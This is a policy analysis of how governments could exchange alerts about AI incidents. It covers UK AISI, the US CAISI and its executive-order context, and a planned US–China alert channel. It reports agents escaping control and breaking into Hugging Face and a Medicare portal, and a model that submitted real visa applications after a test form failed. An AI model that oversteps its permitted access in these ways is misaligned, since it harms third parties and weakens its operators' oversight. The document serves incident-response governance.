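The turn to security probably makes Britain a better contact point but a worse host. UK AISI can now quickly reach British crisis officials through the NCSC, but a host must also be acceptable to states that do not trust one another. UK AISI could reduce this problem by keeping only the contact list and the message format, and letting members send alerts directly to each other. It would then see very little that anyone needed to protect from GCHQ, but it would also lose the chance to connect incidents in different countries.

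### Who hears about the coordinator's own incidents

In July the institute decided for itself whom to tell and when, and did so reasonably well. It briefed the national authority the same day and went public in a week, whereas OpenAI took 29 days to warn Australia after writing up the Medicare breach. One could fairly conclude that an extra body would add paperwork to a system that had worked.

But the coordinator also wrote the main account of its own failure. The incident report describes the agents' conduct as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". Willison, looking at the same facts, described an institute that had given agents open internet access, removed their filters and then accidentally attacked other people. Both descriptions are defensible, which is a good reason for someone outside AISI to examine the evidence.

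UK AISI agreed with this in principle and planned an independent review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. As of 26 October, its published updates included no such review, though METR may still have been working on one. The review in OpenAI's case came sooner. Two METR staff and a contractor from another research group published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) 36 days after OpenAI made its role public.

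A review weeks later is useful for learning but cannot replace an alert. A non-profit also has no authority to wake a minister or handle another state's secrets. The NCSC can do both, but it answers to the same government as UK AISI, so an investigation by British intelligence would not reassure a foreign state that suspected a British cover-up.

Even if everyone trusted the institute completely, an outside recipient would also be useful because the institute's staff could be too busy dealing with their own incident. On 28 July they were stopping tests, isolating machines and searching 122 runs for further damage, and they had shut off access to models that might have helped them read the logs. If the malicious code had spread that afternoon, the institute, as coordinator, would have had to contain the incident, answer questions about it and pass alerts between other countries at the same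 time.

The Network could deal with this without a new organisation by naming a second member to receive reports about the coordinator, decide whether the other members need to know, and take over the contact list while the coordinator is busy with an incident of its own. Singapore would be a reasonable choice because it has led joint exercises, does not belong to the Five Eyes, and starts its working day at one or two in the morning London time.

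## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation after the 2026 executive order

The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal belonged to an American company, as does the one in the Lisbon example. A network of contact points would therefore depend more on the US contact point than on any other. Foreign institutes would probably try the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) first, because it represents the United States in the Network. But in 2026 President Trump gave most of the new security work on advanced models to other parts of the government, and by November CAISI had a new name and no permanent director.

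### Industry's contact in government

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. It has no regulatory powers, so it has always relied on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements in August 2024, which let the institute's staff test major new models before and after release.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and gave it a new mission. It became industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. Lutnick also wanted it to lead unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments. That last task could conflict with warning those governments about an American company's AI agent.

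Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, so CAISI's staff now have working contacts at five of the largest developers. But the agreements cover testing and research, and letting officials test a model before release does not commit a company to alert them when a training run goes wrong.

The centre knows more about some AI risks than others. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, developed with the centre. The answers could be used for legitimate chemistry or for a weapon. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally got half the questions right, while the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even when they recognised the possible misuse. If a foreign government asked whether a model could have helped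 someone make a poison, CAISI could start from those results. They don't cover an agent moving between rented servers, and in June 2026 Trump gave other agencies the job of measuring how well models can hack.

### The order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can use it to coordinate their searches for flaws and decide which to fix first. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as GOLD EAGLE (White House, 2026).

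The order also gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to complete two joint tasks. They had to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the NSA's director would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". They also had to offer developers a way to voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. CISA alone had to issue binding directives to strengthen civilian agencies' defences, and it had to help small utilities, hospitals and banks obtain better tools.

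These agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, along with several other parties. The department has no other role under the order, and Trump did not mention CAISI in it.

A companion memorandum, NSPM-11, deals with AI in the military and intelligence agencies. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for experts considering government work, lists its assignments, none of which go to the Commerce Department. The NSA is to help willing companies secure their technology, and the Director of National Intelligence is to prioritize intelligence on foreign AI. The federal personnel office is to assemble a vetted reserve of outside AI experts, which could be valuable to an emergency desk if its members agree to take calls at night.

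Tess deBlanc-Knowles, one of the experts in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, objected that the order sets up a second track for evaluations that CAISI had previously led. Companies might not know which agency to work with, or on what. That confusion would be a nuisance before a planned test, but much worse if an engineer had to report an escaped AI agent outside working hours.

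The order does not provide for such an engineer because it does not deal with incidents. GOLD EAGLE takes reports of software flaws, which are easy to confuse with incidents. OpenAI's report to Australia described its agent's break-in as a vulnerability, and a company could make the same mistake with GOLD EAGLE. Officials might then fix the flaw the agent had used while the agent continued elsewhere.

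The voluntary arrangement with developers has a similar gap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the final version had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by their unreleased models. The Hugging Face breach was largely such an incident. The White House had shown companies the document in August without letting them scan or photograph it. The arrangement may still provide for confidential reports, which would be more useful in an emergency than public ones, but a foreign government has no way to find out.

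### A reporting line from the companies

CAISI had just lost its chief when the first serious incident became public. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported the resignation on 20 July, the day before OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face breach. In a letter to Trump dated 30 July and published by the American advocacy group ARI (2026), AI experts said the breach had exposed how little insight the government had into frontier models.

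Trump's main response, in October, was a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group is very senior, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

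Its first case involved an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during a test. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department site and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the department processed none of them and that Anthropic itself told the government about the episode.

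The task force then told developers to disclose incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to build a system for these disclosures. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, but Michael has threatened to use export controls and other executive tools on uncooperative companies, in an interview for The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*.

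Michael's system could remove the first obstacle in the Lisbon case, the lack of an obvious person to call or a clear duty to call anyone. It might also frighten companies into waiting for legal advice before they report, because the task force's leaders have warned that they will not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. Michael could offset this with the kind of protection for early reports that GovAI recommends.

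CAISI did help decide what companies should report. The day after the meeting, it published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for handling incidents in training and testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, and its ninth practice is to notify the government. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures.

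This is a much better trigger for an alert than California's definition, because an engineer can often tell from the logs that an agent has broken its limits long before anyone knows whether it has hurt somebody. The practices are meant for organisations that evaluate models as well as those that train them, so a tester in UK AISI's position last July would have had guidance to follow. However, companies are not required to follow any of the ten practices.

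### The position at the end of 2026

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its staff have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Fall, left in July, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

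The centre receives $10 million a year, the same as in 2024. The Associated Press says this is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. The American centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Without the safety reports, other members of the Network have less warning of what new American models can do, and some of them have trouble getting access to the models themselves.

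It is too early to dismiss the centre. It was still producing joint guidance in October, and Horizon noted that the Commerce Department had regained some influence within weeks of the June order. Some people quoted by the Associated Press expect closer ties with the White House to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Congress could also make its position more secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. Until Congress passes such a bill, a foreign government cannot be sure that its contact at the centre will have the same job next year.

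### Why some want a civilian evaluator

OpenAI has been among the strongest advocates of keeping CAISI at the centre of model testing. Horizon reports that the company and others argued for putting evaluations in a civilian agency instead of the NSA. OpenAI published its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the same day as Trump's order.

The company has an obvious interest in the matter. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American non-profit, noted in its comments on the plan that CAISI would later work with the companies it was evaluating to decide how to test for dangers such as loss of control. As an intelligence agency, the NSA might be less accommodating to those companies. It also has one of the government's strongest cybersecurity workforces, which a centre with CAISI's budget cannot match.

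The better argument for a civilian body is that it can tell other people more. DeBlanc-Knowles pointed out that officials cannot openly share the criteria of a classified test. Steven Tiell, another of the Atlantic Council's experts, objected that states, cities and infrastructure operators would have to act on assessments they could not check. Foreign governments would be in an even weaker position. If the NSA concluded from classified results that an agent was likely to attack water pumps, someone would have to clear that conclusion for release before the US could share it with Portugal or Brazil. Both governments might also be as wary of sharing information with the NSA as with GCHQ.

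The centre also needs independence so that contact points abroad can trust that a reassuring message from Washington reflects what its analysts found. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that White House officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. If the White House edited even one such message, recipients would have reason to doubt the rest.

CAISI would not need to do all the testing itself. The NSA already works with it on evaluations and could continue to handle the classified part. But the people who explain a model's behaviour to foreign colleagues at night should have their own unclassified results and permission to discuss them.

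### Who would answer in Washington

Four offices have some claim to be the American contact point.

| Office | Staffing at night | Authority | Knowledge of models | Foreign ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | No known night desk | None over companies; works by agreement | Tests models from leading developers | The Network, especially UK AISI |
| CISA | Round-the-clock operations centre, but about a third fewer staff than a year before | Can give binding directives to civilian federal agencies | Mainly cybersecurity; helps run the classified test | Regular work with foreign cybersecurity agencies |
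| Treasury | No known night desk for AI | Leads GOLD EAGLE and security for the financial sector | Relatively new to AI | Finance ministries; AI talks with Beijing |
| White House | Situation Room open at all hours | Can direct agencies and reach ministers | Depends on the agencies | Direct contact with other leaders' offices |

The Treasury looks like the weakest of the four as an AI emergency contact point. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* (2026), Nicholas Leiserson called its leadership of the clearinghouse "deeply concerning" because neither AI nor cybersecurity is among its core skills. It would be the right office to call about an uncontrolled AI agent in the banking system, but it would have to pass on messages about most other emergencies.

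The White House can order almost anyone in the government to act, but it would need CAISI or the NSA to tell it what the agent was doing, and it should not have to deal with every false alarm. A direct line to the White House also makes a small technical warning look like a diplomatic event, which might discourage other governments from using it. The White House is better suited to handling warnings that a duty officer has escalated.

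CISA seems the best office to take emergency calls about AI. Its staff already handle urgent calls about computer systems, help infrastructure owners and work with similar agencies abroad. They lack detailed knowledge of frontier models, but CAISI could supply it by keeping a list of analysts who agree to be called at night. If CAISI still has about a dozen technical staff, each would be on call roughly one week in twelve, which is much less work than staffing a permanent desk.

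In the Lisbon case, the California company would call CISA shortly before 3 a.m. Washington time. The duty officer would bring in a CAISI analyst, who would go through the logs with the company's engineer and judge whether the agent was still active. Meanwhile, the officer would call Portugal. The White House would be told immediately, but nobody would wait for its permission unless the alert contained intelligence or the company refused to shut something down.

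CISA's problems would need fixing first. Horizon reports that the agency is on its third acting director and has had no recent Senate-confirmed head. It has also had trouble with incident reporting. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents, but four years later the Institute for Security and Technology complained that officials had still not settled which incidents must be reported. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, testimony to two House subcommittees, Leiserson (2026) asked Congress to strengthen the country's institutions for such incidents.

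Michael's reporting system could complicate this arrangement. If companies report to the Pentagon while foreign governments call CISA or CAISI, reports about the same emergency could reach different agencies. For example, the Pentagon might know that an agent had escaped in California, while CISA knew that somebody had stolen passwords in Lisbon. Whoever designs the system should make sure that one duty officer sees both reports, whichever office receives them first.

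### Telling the allies

The June order also left out other governments. Fatima Faisal Khan, another contributor to *Rapid Reaction*, criticised it for treating AI security as a domestic problem. She noted that the clearinghouse had "no built-in mechanism for allied exchange" and argued that it would therefore work with an incomplete picture of the threat. According to Khan, the other Five Eyes countries were already building their own arrangements for sharing incidents.

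NSPM-11 fills a small part of the gap. Under it, the State Department is to help develop a strategy for engaging allies on threats from foreign AI, and to share intelligence findings with them as appropriate. This would cover a warning about a Chinese model, for example, but not clearly one about an American company's agent, the case where the United States would know most and its allies least.

Will LaRivee, writing for the Atlantic Council, saw a "narrow but real" opening for international cooperation, perhaps through common tests and coordinated disclosure of software flaws. GOLD EAGLE could be a useful start because, if it found the flaw that an agent had used, it could pass a fix to allied cybersecurity agencies without revealing anything about the model. The agencies would still need another source of information about the agent.

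Export controls might make that news harder to send. In June, the Commerce Department used them to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, according to Horizon. A duty officer dealing with such a model might have to ask whether describing its behaviour to someone in Lisbon counted as an export. A lawyer could probably answer that easily during working hours, and could also write an exemption for emergency warnings in advance.

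The task force has until mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI, which gives Michael time to add a way to warn other countries to his system. He could adopt a rule that when a company's report names a target abroad, the officer who receives it immediately warns that country, using a short list of facts already approved for release. He would need a phone number in Lisbon that someone answers even at eight on a Saturday morning.

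## China's absence and the planned US–China alert channel

China, one of the two leading AI powers, is not a member of the Network. An alert sent to the members would not reach Beijing, and a Chinese company that lost control of an agent would have no contact in the Network to call. Even a perfect contact point in Washington would not fill this gap. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents, but by early December they had not announced who would answer it.

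### How China came to be outside

China signed the Bletchley summit's declaration in November 2023 with 27 other countries and the European Union, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the summit. The split began on the second day, when Britain gathered a smaller group to discuss how governments should test models before release. Ten countries and the EU backed that plan without China. The same ten and the EU signed the Seoul statement of intent the following May.

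Chinese officials also attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign its closing statement. The leaders had agreed on a network of institutes the day before, in a session without China. When the Network launched that November, its members were again American allies and partners.

None of the founders published a reason for leaving China out. China had no national AI safety institute in 2024, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Kenya joined without one. Membership probably followed from the group that Britain had assembled at Bletchley, and the United States, which hosted the launch, had little wish to add a rival. There is no public record of Beijing asking to join. China does sign some statements on AI that its rivals won't. In February 2025 it endorsed the Paris summit's declaration, which Britain and the United States refused to do.

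### Who could take a call in China

China gained a rough counterpart to the institutes that same month, when Chinese experts presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris. It links existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Its members test models and study their risks, so they could talk to UK AISI or Singapore's institute as equals. The association looks weak as a contact point because it has no known overnight staff and no power over companies, and its members could easily leave a message unanswered while they worked out who should handle it.

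CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, would be a better office to call. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and already handles requests from similar teams abroad. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour, so someone in the reporting system has to be on duty at all hours. CNCERT's staff know networks better than they know frontier models, and would need the association's experts on call, much as CISA would need CAISI's.

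A foreign government might still hesitate to tell CNCERT about a flaw in its pump-control software. A 2021 regulation requires companies in China to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western security researchers suspect that Chinese intelligence sees the reports. The Chinese government has equally good reason to be careful about what reaches the NSA.

China has put most of its diplomatic effort into other forums. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. These efforts are mostly about development and a say in the rules, and none is known to include an emergency line. They give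 Beijing an alternative to asking to join a body that others designed.

### A warning about a model anyone can download

Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) explain in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that almost all Chinese models are open-weight because China wants to embed them in technology at home and abroad. Hugging Face's analysts used one of these models, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, to read the logs of the July attack.

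Suppose the agent threatening the Lisbon firm runs on a Chinese open-weight model. Contacting the developer then only partly meets the requirement to reach someone there who can stop the system, because the developer cannot switch off a copy on someone else's servers and may not know it exists. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, made the same point in a speech in December, saying "Released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*).

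A Chinese contact point would still be useful. If the agent were running on the developer's own paid service, the company could close the account. If it had rented servers from a Chinese cloud provider, Chinese officials could have them shut down, which a duty officer in Lisbon could not do. The developer's engineers would also know unpublished details, such as how the model behaves when it loses access to its tools.

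The Network could manage much of the rest without help, because analysts at any member institute could download the model and test it overnight. Chinese analysts cannot do this with the best American models, which are closed. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic left Chinese institutions out of Project Glasswing, which it set up to let outside organisations use its Mythos model to strengthen their defences, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. If Washington warned Beijing about an escaped agent based on Mythos, Chinese experts would have to take the American description on trust, so the Chinese side would depend more on the caller's honesty.

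It also matters who sends an alert. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television on 20 November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. American officials also accuse Chinese firms of building their models on American ones. If ten governments friendly to Washington issued an alert naming a Chinese model, officials in Beijing could reasonably see it as part of the same campaign. They might deny everything, and the developer might stop answering questions.

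Careful wording would help a little. An alert can name the model, state that the sender does not know who is running it, and ask the developer two or three specific questions. The sender usually will not know. A criminal in any country could have downloaded an open-weight model, so its name reveals almost nothing about who launched the attack.

### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

The bilateral channel began with Trump's visit to Beijing in mid-May. China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said the aim was a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework and that the long-term prospects for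 cooperation were promising.

Commentators on both sides expected little from the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted a regular exchange of technical information. They thought the crisis management mechanism with agreed red lines suggested by the analyst Paul Triolo was too much to hope for in the next phase, but they allowed for a commitment to get in touch between meetings if something urgent happened. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong quoted by Asia Times, predicted "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and suspected the United States of using the talks to push global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage.

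Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" on Sunday 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. It would cover AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that Bessent presented it as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls on AI chips were not part of the talks, although Beijing had long wanted to reopen the issue. The Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal.

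Xi then spent three days in Washington. He told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology, according to the Chinese readout described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). On 25 September, Kelly and colleagues wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

Within a day both governments had published statements that went further. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced on 26 September that they had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI and "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". Kelly and colleagues were still right that the leaders had signed nothing on AI, and the channel is based on a sentence in each government's account of the visit. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two militaries, however, are to get a signed memorandum on crisis communications.

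*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes nearly matching sentences from the White House and the Chinese State Council. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence", while the State Council promised one for "AI incidents". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also said the leaders had chosen the new term together, but the Chinese text kept the old one. The difference is probably just a matter of names, but a duty officer might hesitate over whether a cheap, fairly simple agent had caused a "super intelligence incident", and would have less reason to hesitate under the Chinese wording.

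### What came of the November talks

Both governments had promised another exchange in November. Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the two countries planned a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary of the agenda did not include those subjects. A week after the speech, the governments had not announced a date for the talks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

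Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", and that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Bessent later added that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. That commitment is meaningful but does not concern the alert channel, and the published accounts of the meeting do not mention progress on the channel.

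No report of a separate November round has appeared. Officials may have met quietly or included the AI talks in the summit. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), a notice for an online discussion on 23 November, still described the two countries as moving forward with the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The mood in Shenzhen was mixed, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call to keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that Xi asked the two countries to coordinate on safety. An alert channel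 ought to suit both leaders because it would not impose any regulation.

### What the two governments have left open

EconoTimes lists three gaps in the public record: what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel, and what either side should do after an alert.

American officials have given two descriptions of which incidents should be reported. In September the test was whether an incident amounted to a national security event. The Hugging Face breach shows how hard that test would be to apply, because the answer depended on who was running the agents. In November Bessent spoke of a serious incident involving a government's own models. This rule is better in one respect, because a government that reports on its own country's models is admitting a problem, not accusing the other side. But it fits open-weight models badly. If a gang in a third country used a Chinese model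 to attack an American hospital, China would have a duty to report an attack it knew nothing about, while the United States, which did know, would have no such duty.

It is also unsettled who will staff the channel, though trade officials have handled the talks so far. The Treasury leads for the United States, which gives it a foreign role in AI alongside its domestic one. He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang represented China in New York. China's commerce ministry described that meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Relying on these officials has advantages, since they talk often and can reach their leaders. But they cannot interpret an AI agent's logs, and a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could disrupt the channel when it is needed.

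When the US and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Because of this mismatch, the conversation drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander fear a repeat and want each side to send senior officials together with specialists. An alert line also needs both on call at all hours.

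In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack. For example, engineers at a Chinese power company might find an American-made agent in their network, prompting Beijing to call Washington. If the Americans spent six hours checking with the developer before replying, Beijing could take this careful delay as a sign of guilt. A duty to acknowledge every message within minutes, even with "we don't know yet", would probably prevent more harm than a precise threshold for giving notice.

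Experience with other US–China lines gives some reason to doubt that the planned alert channel would work in a crisis. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his counterpart in Beijing, who declined, although the line was working. Chinese leaders have sometimes shown displeasure by refusing to talk, and an AI incident that embarrassed either government could tempt it to do the same. Using a line routinely makes a refusal less likely. Operators on the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow exchanged test messages every hour, so answering was never a political decision. A weekly test call between two named duty desks would be a modest start, and would confirm that both desks exist.

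### What Beijing has said

Chinese officials have confirmed the channel but given no details. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, on 28 September whether the bilateral dialogue followed an American model and marked a shift in China's position. Guo replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the dialogue "and other channels", on the basis of respect, fairness and reciprocity.

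Guo's colleague Mao Ning was sharper on 16 November, when a reporter asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries. Mao said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive small circles, as the Chinese news site Jiemian reported in *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). The question was not about the Network, but Beijing could easily describe the Network the same way, since it includes nine countries and the EU but not China.

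### A British call for hotlines

Britain has now raised the subject too. At the Doha Forum on 5 December, Metreweli called for crisis hotlines with China on AI. She also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai", in Constantin's paraphrase, to open their models to independent testers before release. Metreweli warned of a period of broad cyber disruption and pointed out that UK AISI receives only 0.004 per cent of global spending on AI.

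The head of a spy service is an unusual advocate for sharing warnings with China, but a persuasive one, because MI6 is unlikely to be accused of being naive about Beijing. The proposal also matters to the Network because Britain coordinates it. If Britain opened its own line to China, members could reach Beijing without going through the United States. MI6 should not run the line, because Beijing would be at least as wary of a spy service as of an institute close to GCHQ. The science ministry would have a somewhat better chance of an honest conversation.

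### Giving China a seat

The simplest response to China's absence is to invite it to join. No list of contact points can meet the coverage requirement, one of the six, without the country that makes the most widely used open models. Membership would also address Mao's complaint about exclusive circles. The work poses little danger, since the joint tests have used little secret material. Chinese researchers who took part would also gain the personal contacts that members already have. MacCarthy and Schonander call China's exclusion unfortunate.

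But the Network seems to need near-consensus even to change its name, and the United States, which sees its own participation as a way to counter authoritarian influence, would almost certainly object to admitting China. Even without China, Thurnherr would withhold detailed incident reports from most current members. If China joined, British and American staff would probably share less with everyone, and developers would share less with those staff, so the list would carry fewer useful warnings even though it covered more countries.

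China might also decline to join. Guo's insistence on the UN as the main channel is hard to reconcile with joining late a network whose rules and agenda Western governments wrote. China would more likely want a founding role in a new body.

As a smaller step, Singapore, or another member on reasonable terms with both China and the United States, could run a joint test of an open model with the Chinese association and publish the results. This would not require a vote on membership. It would produce a few personal contacts and show whether Chinese and foreign testers can agree on what an agent did.

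### Keeping the two apart

One argument for keeping the US–China talks separate from the Network is that they are fragile. They survived new chip restrictions in November partly because Bessent and Greer had excluded export controls from the discussions. Adding the concerns of nine more members, from European enforcement to Australian anger over Medicare, could end the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want to see the dialogue work first, and think it might grow over time into a wider network of specialised officials. They would keep regulation and plans for a world AI organisation separate from it.

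Some Chinese observers also see value in the bilateral format. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries "more durable and institutionalized". Guo called the AI dialogue integral to a constructive relationship with Washington. The channel may appeal to Beijing partly because it treats China as one of two equals, whereas in the Network China would be one of eleven members.

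If the US–China channel is separate from the Network, other countries may not receive the warnings sent through it. Suppose a Chinese company lost control of an agent, Beijing told Washington as promised, and the agent then turned up in Lisbon. The American officials who knew about it would be in the Treasury, and nothing obliges them to tell Portugal. They might not even tell CAISI or CISA. Australia took nine days to pass OpenAI's email around its own government, and this warning would have to go from a trade ministry to a technical agency and then to another country. Third countries could set up their own lines to Beijing, as Metreweli suggests for Britain, but Portugal and Kenya would have to wait behind many others.

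### Passing warnings from one to the other

A link between the two channels would address that drawback without requiring China to join the Network or the Network to take part in the US–China talks. One American duty officer, at CISA for instance, would see alerts from both the Network and Beijing. If a message from Beijing showed a danger to Portugal, the officer would pass on only the facts Lisbon needed to act, and could leave out the source. A Network member that found a Chinese server at the centre of an attack could also ask Washington to ask Beijing about it.

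George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism could set a precedent for other countries. China could also extend the mechanism's reach by relaying warnings to its 28 AI partners. Many of them presumably are not members of the Network, and the Network's members would have no way to deliver those warnings to them.

The main objection is that Beijing would say less if it expected ten other governments to read its messages. A Chinese official who admits that an AI agent has escaped is already taking a risk with one foreign power, and the two sides would need a rule to limit that risk. The sender could mark which facts the receiver may pass on, with a default rule that covers warnings to a named target. Guo stressed reciprocity, which would require the same protection for American messages that Beijing passed on.

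The network's members would depend on Washington to pass on alerts promptly. The 17 days in which the White House held new models back from Britain suggest that Washington would sometimes secure American systems first. A British line to Beijing could reduce that dependence by serving as a second relay, if British ministers take up Metreweli's idea and China agrees.

A narrow link of this kind looks better than either membership or complete separation because it requires from each government only the trust needed to get a warning to Lisbon. It cannot begin yet because one end has no known staff. At the Miami summit, the two governments could each name a duty desk and set a date for a first test call, leaving thresholds for later.

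## Two older contact networks: cybercrime police and computer emergency teams

American and Chinese duty desks for AI would be new, but cybercrime police and computer emergency teams have kept international contact lists since the 1990s. Both groups began informally, as the Network did, and each list now covers around a hundred countries.

### A directory for cybercrime police

In December 1997, justice and interior ministers from the G8, a group of seven rich democracies and Russia, agreed that each country would name a computer crime contact available 24 hours a day. The network started operating in March 1998. The ministers wanted speed because an internet company may delete its logs within weeks, while a formal request for evidence from another country can take months.

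The contact in the country where the data is held therefore gets the company to set aside a copy immediately, and the foreign police apply for that copy later through the usual legal channels. Dougherty's *G7 24/7 Cybercrime Network*, a set of slides from the US Justice Department, repeats an old description of this method as a "fast freeze and a slow thaw".

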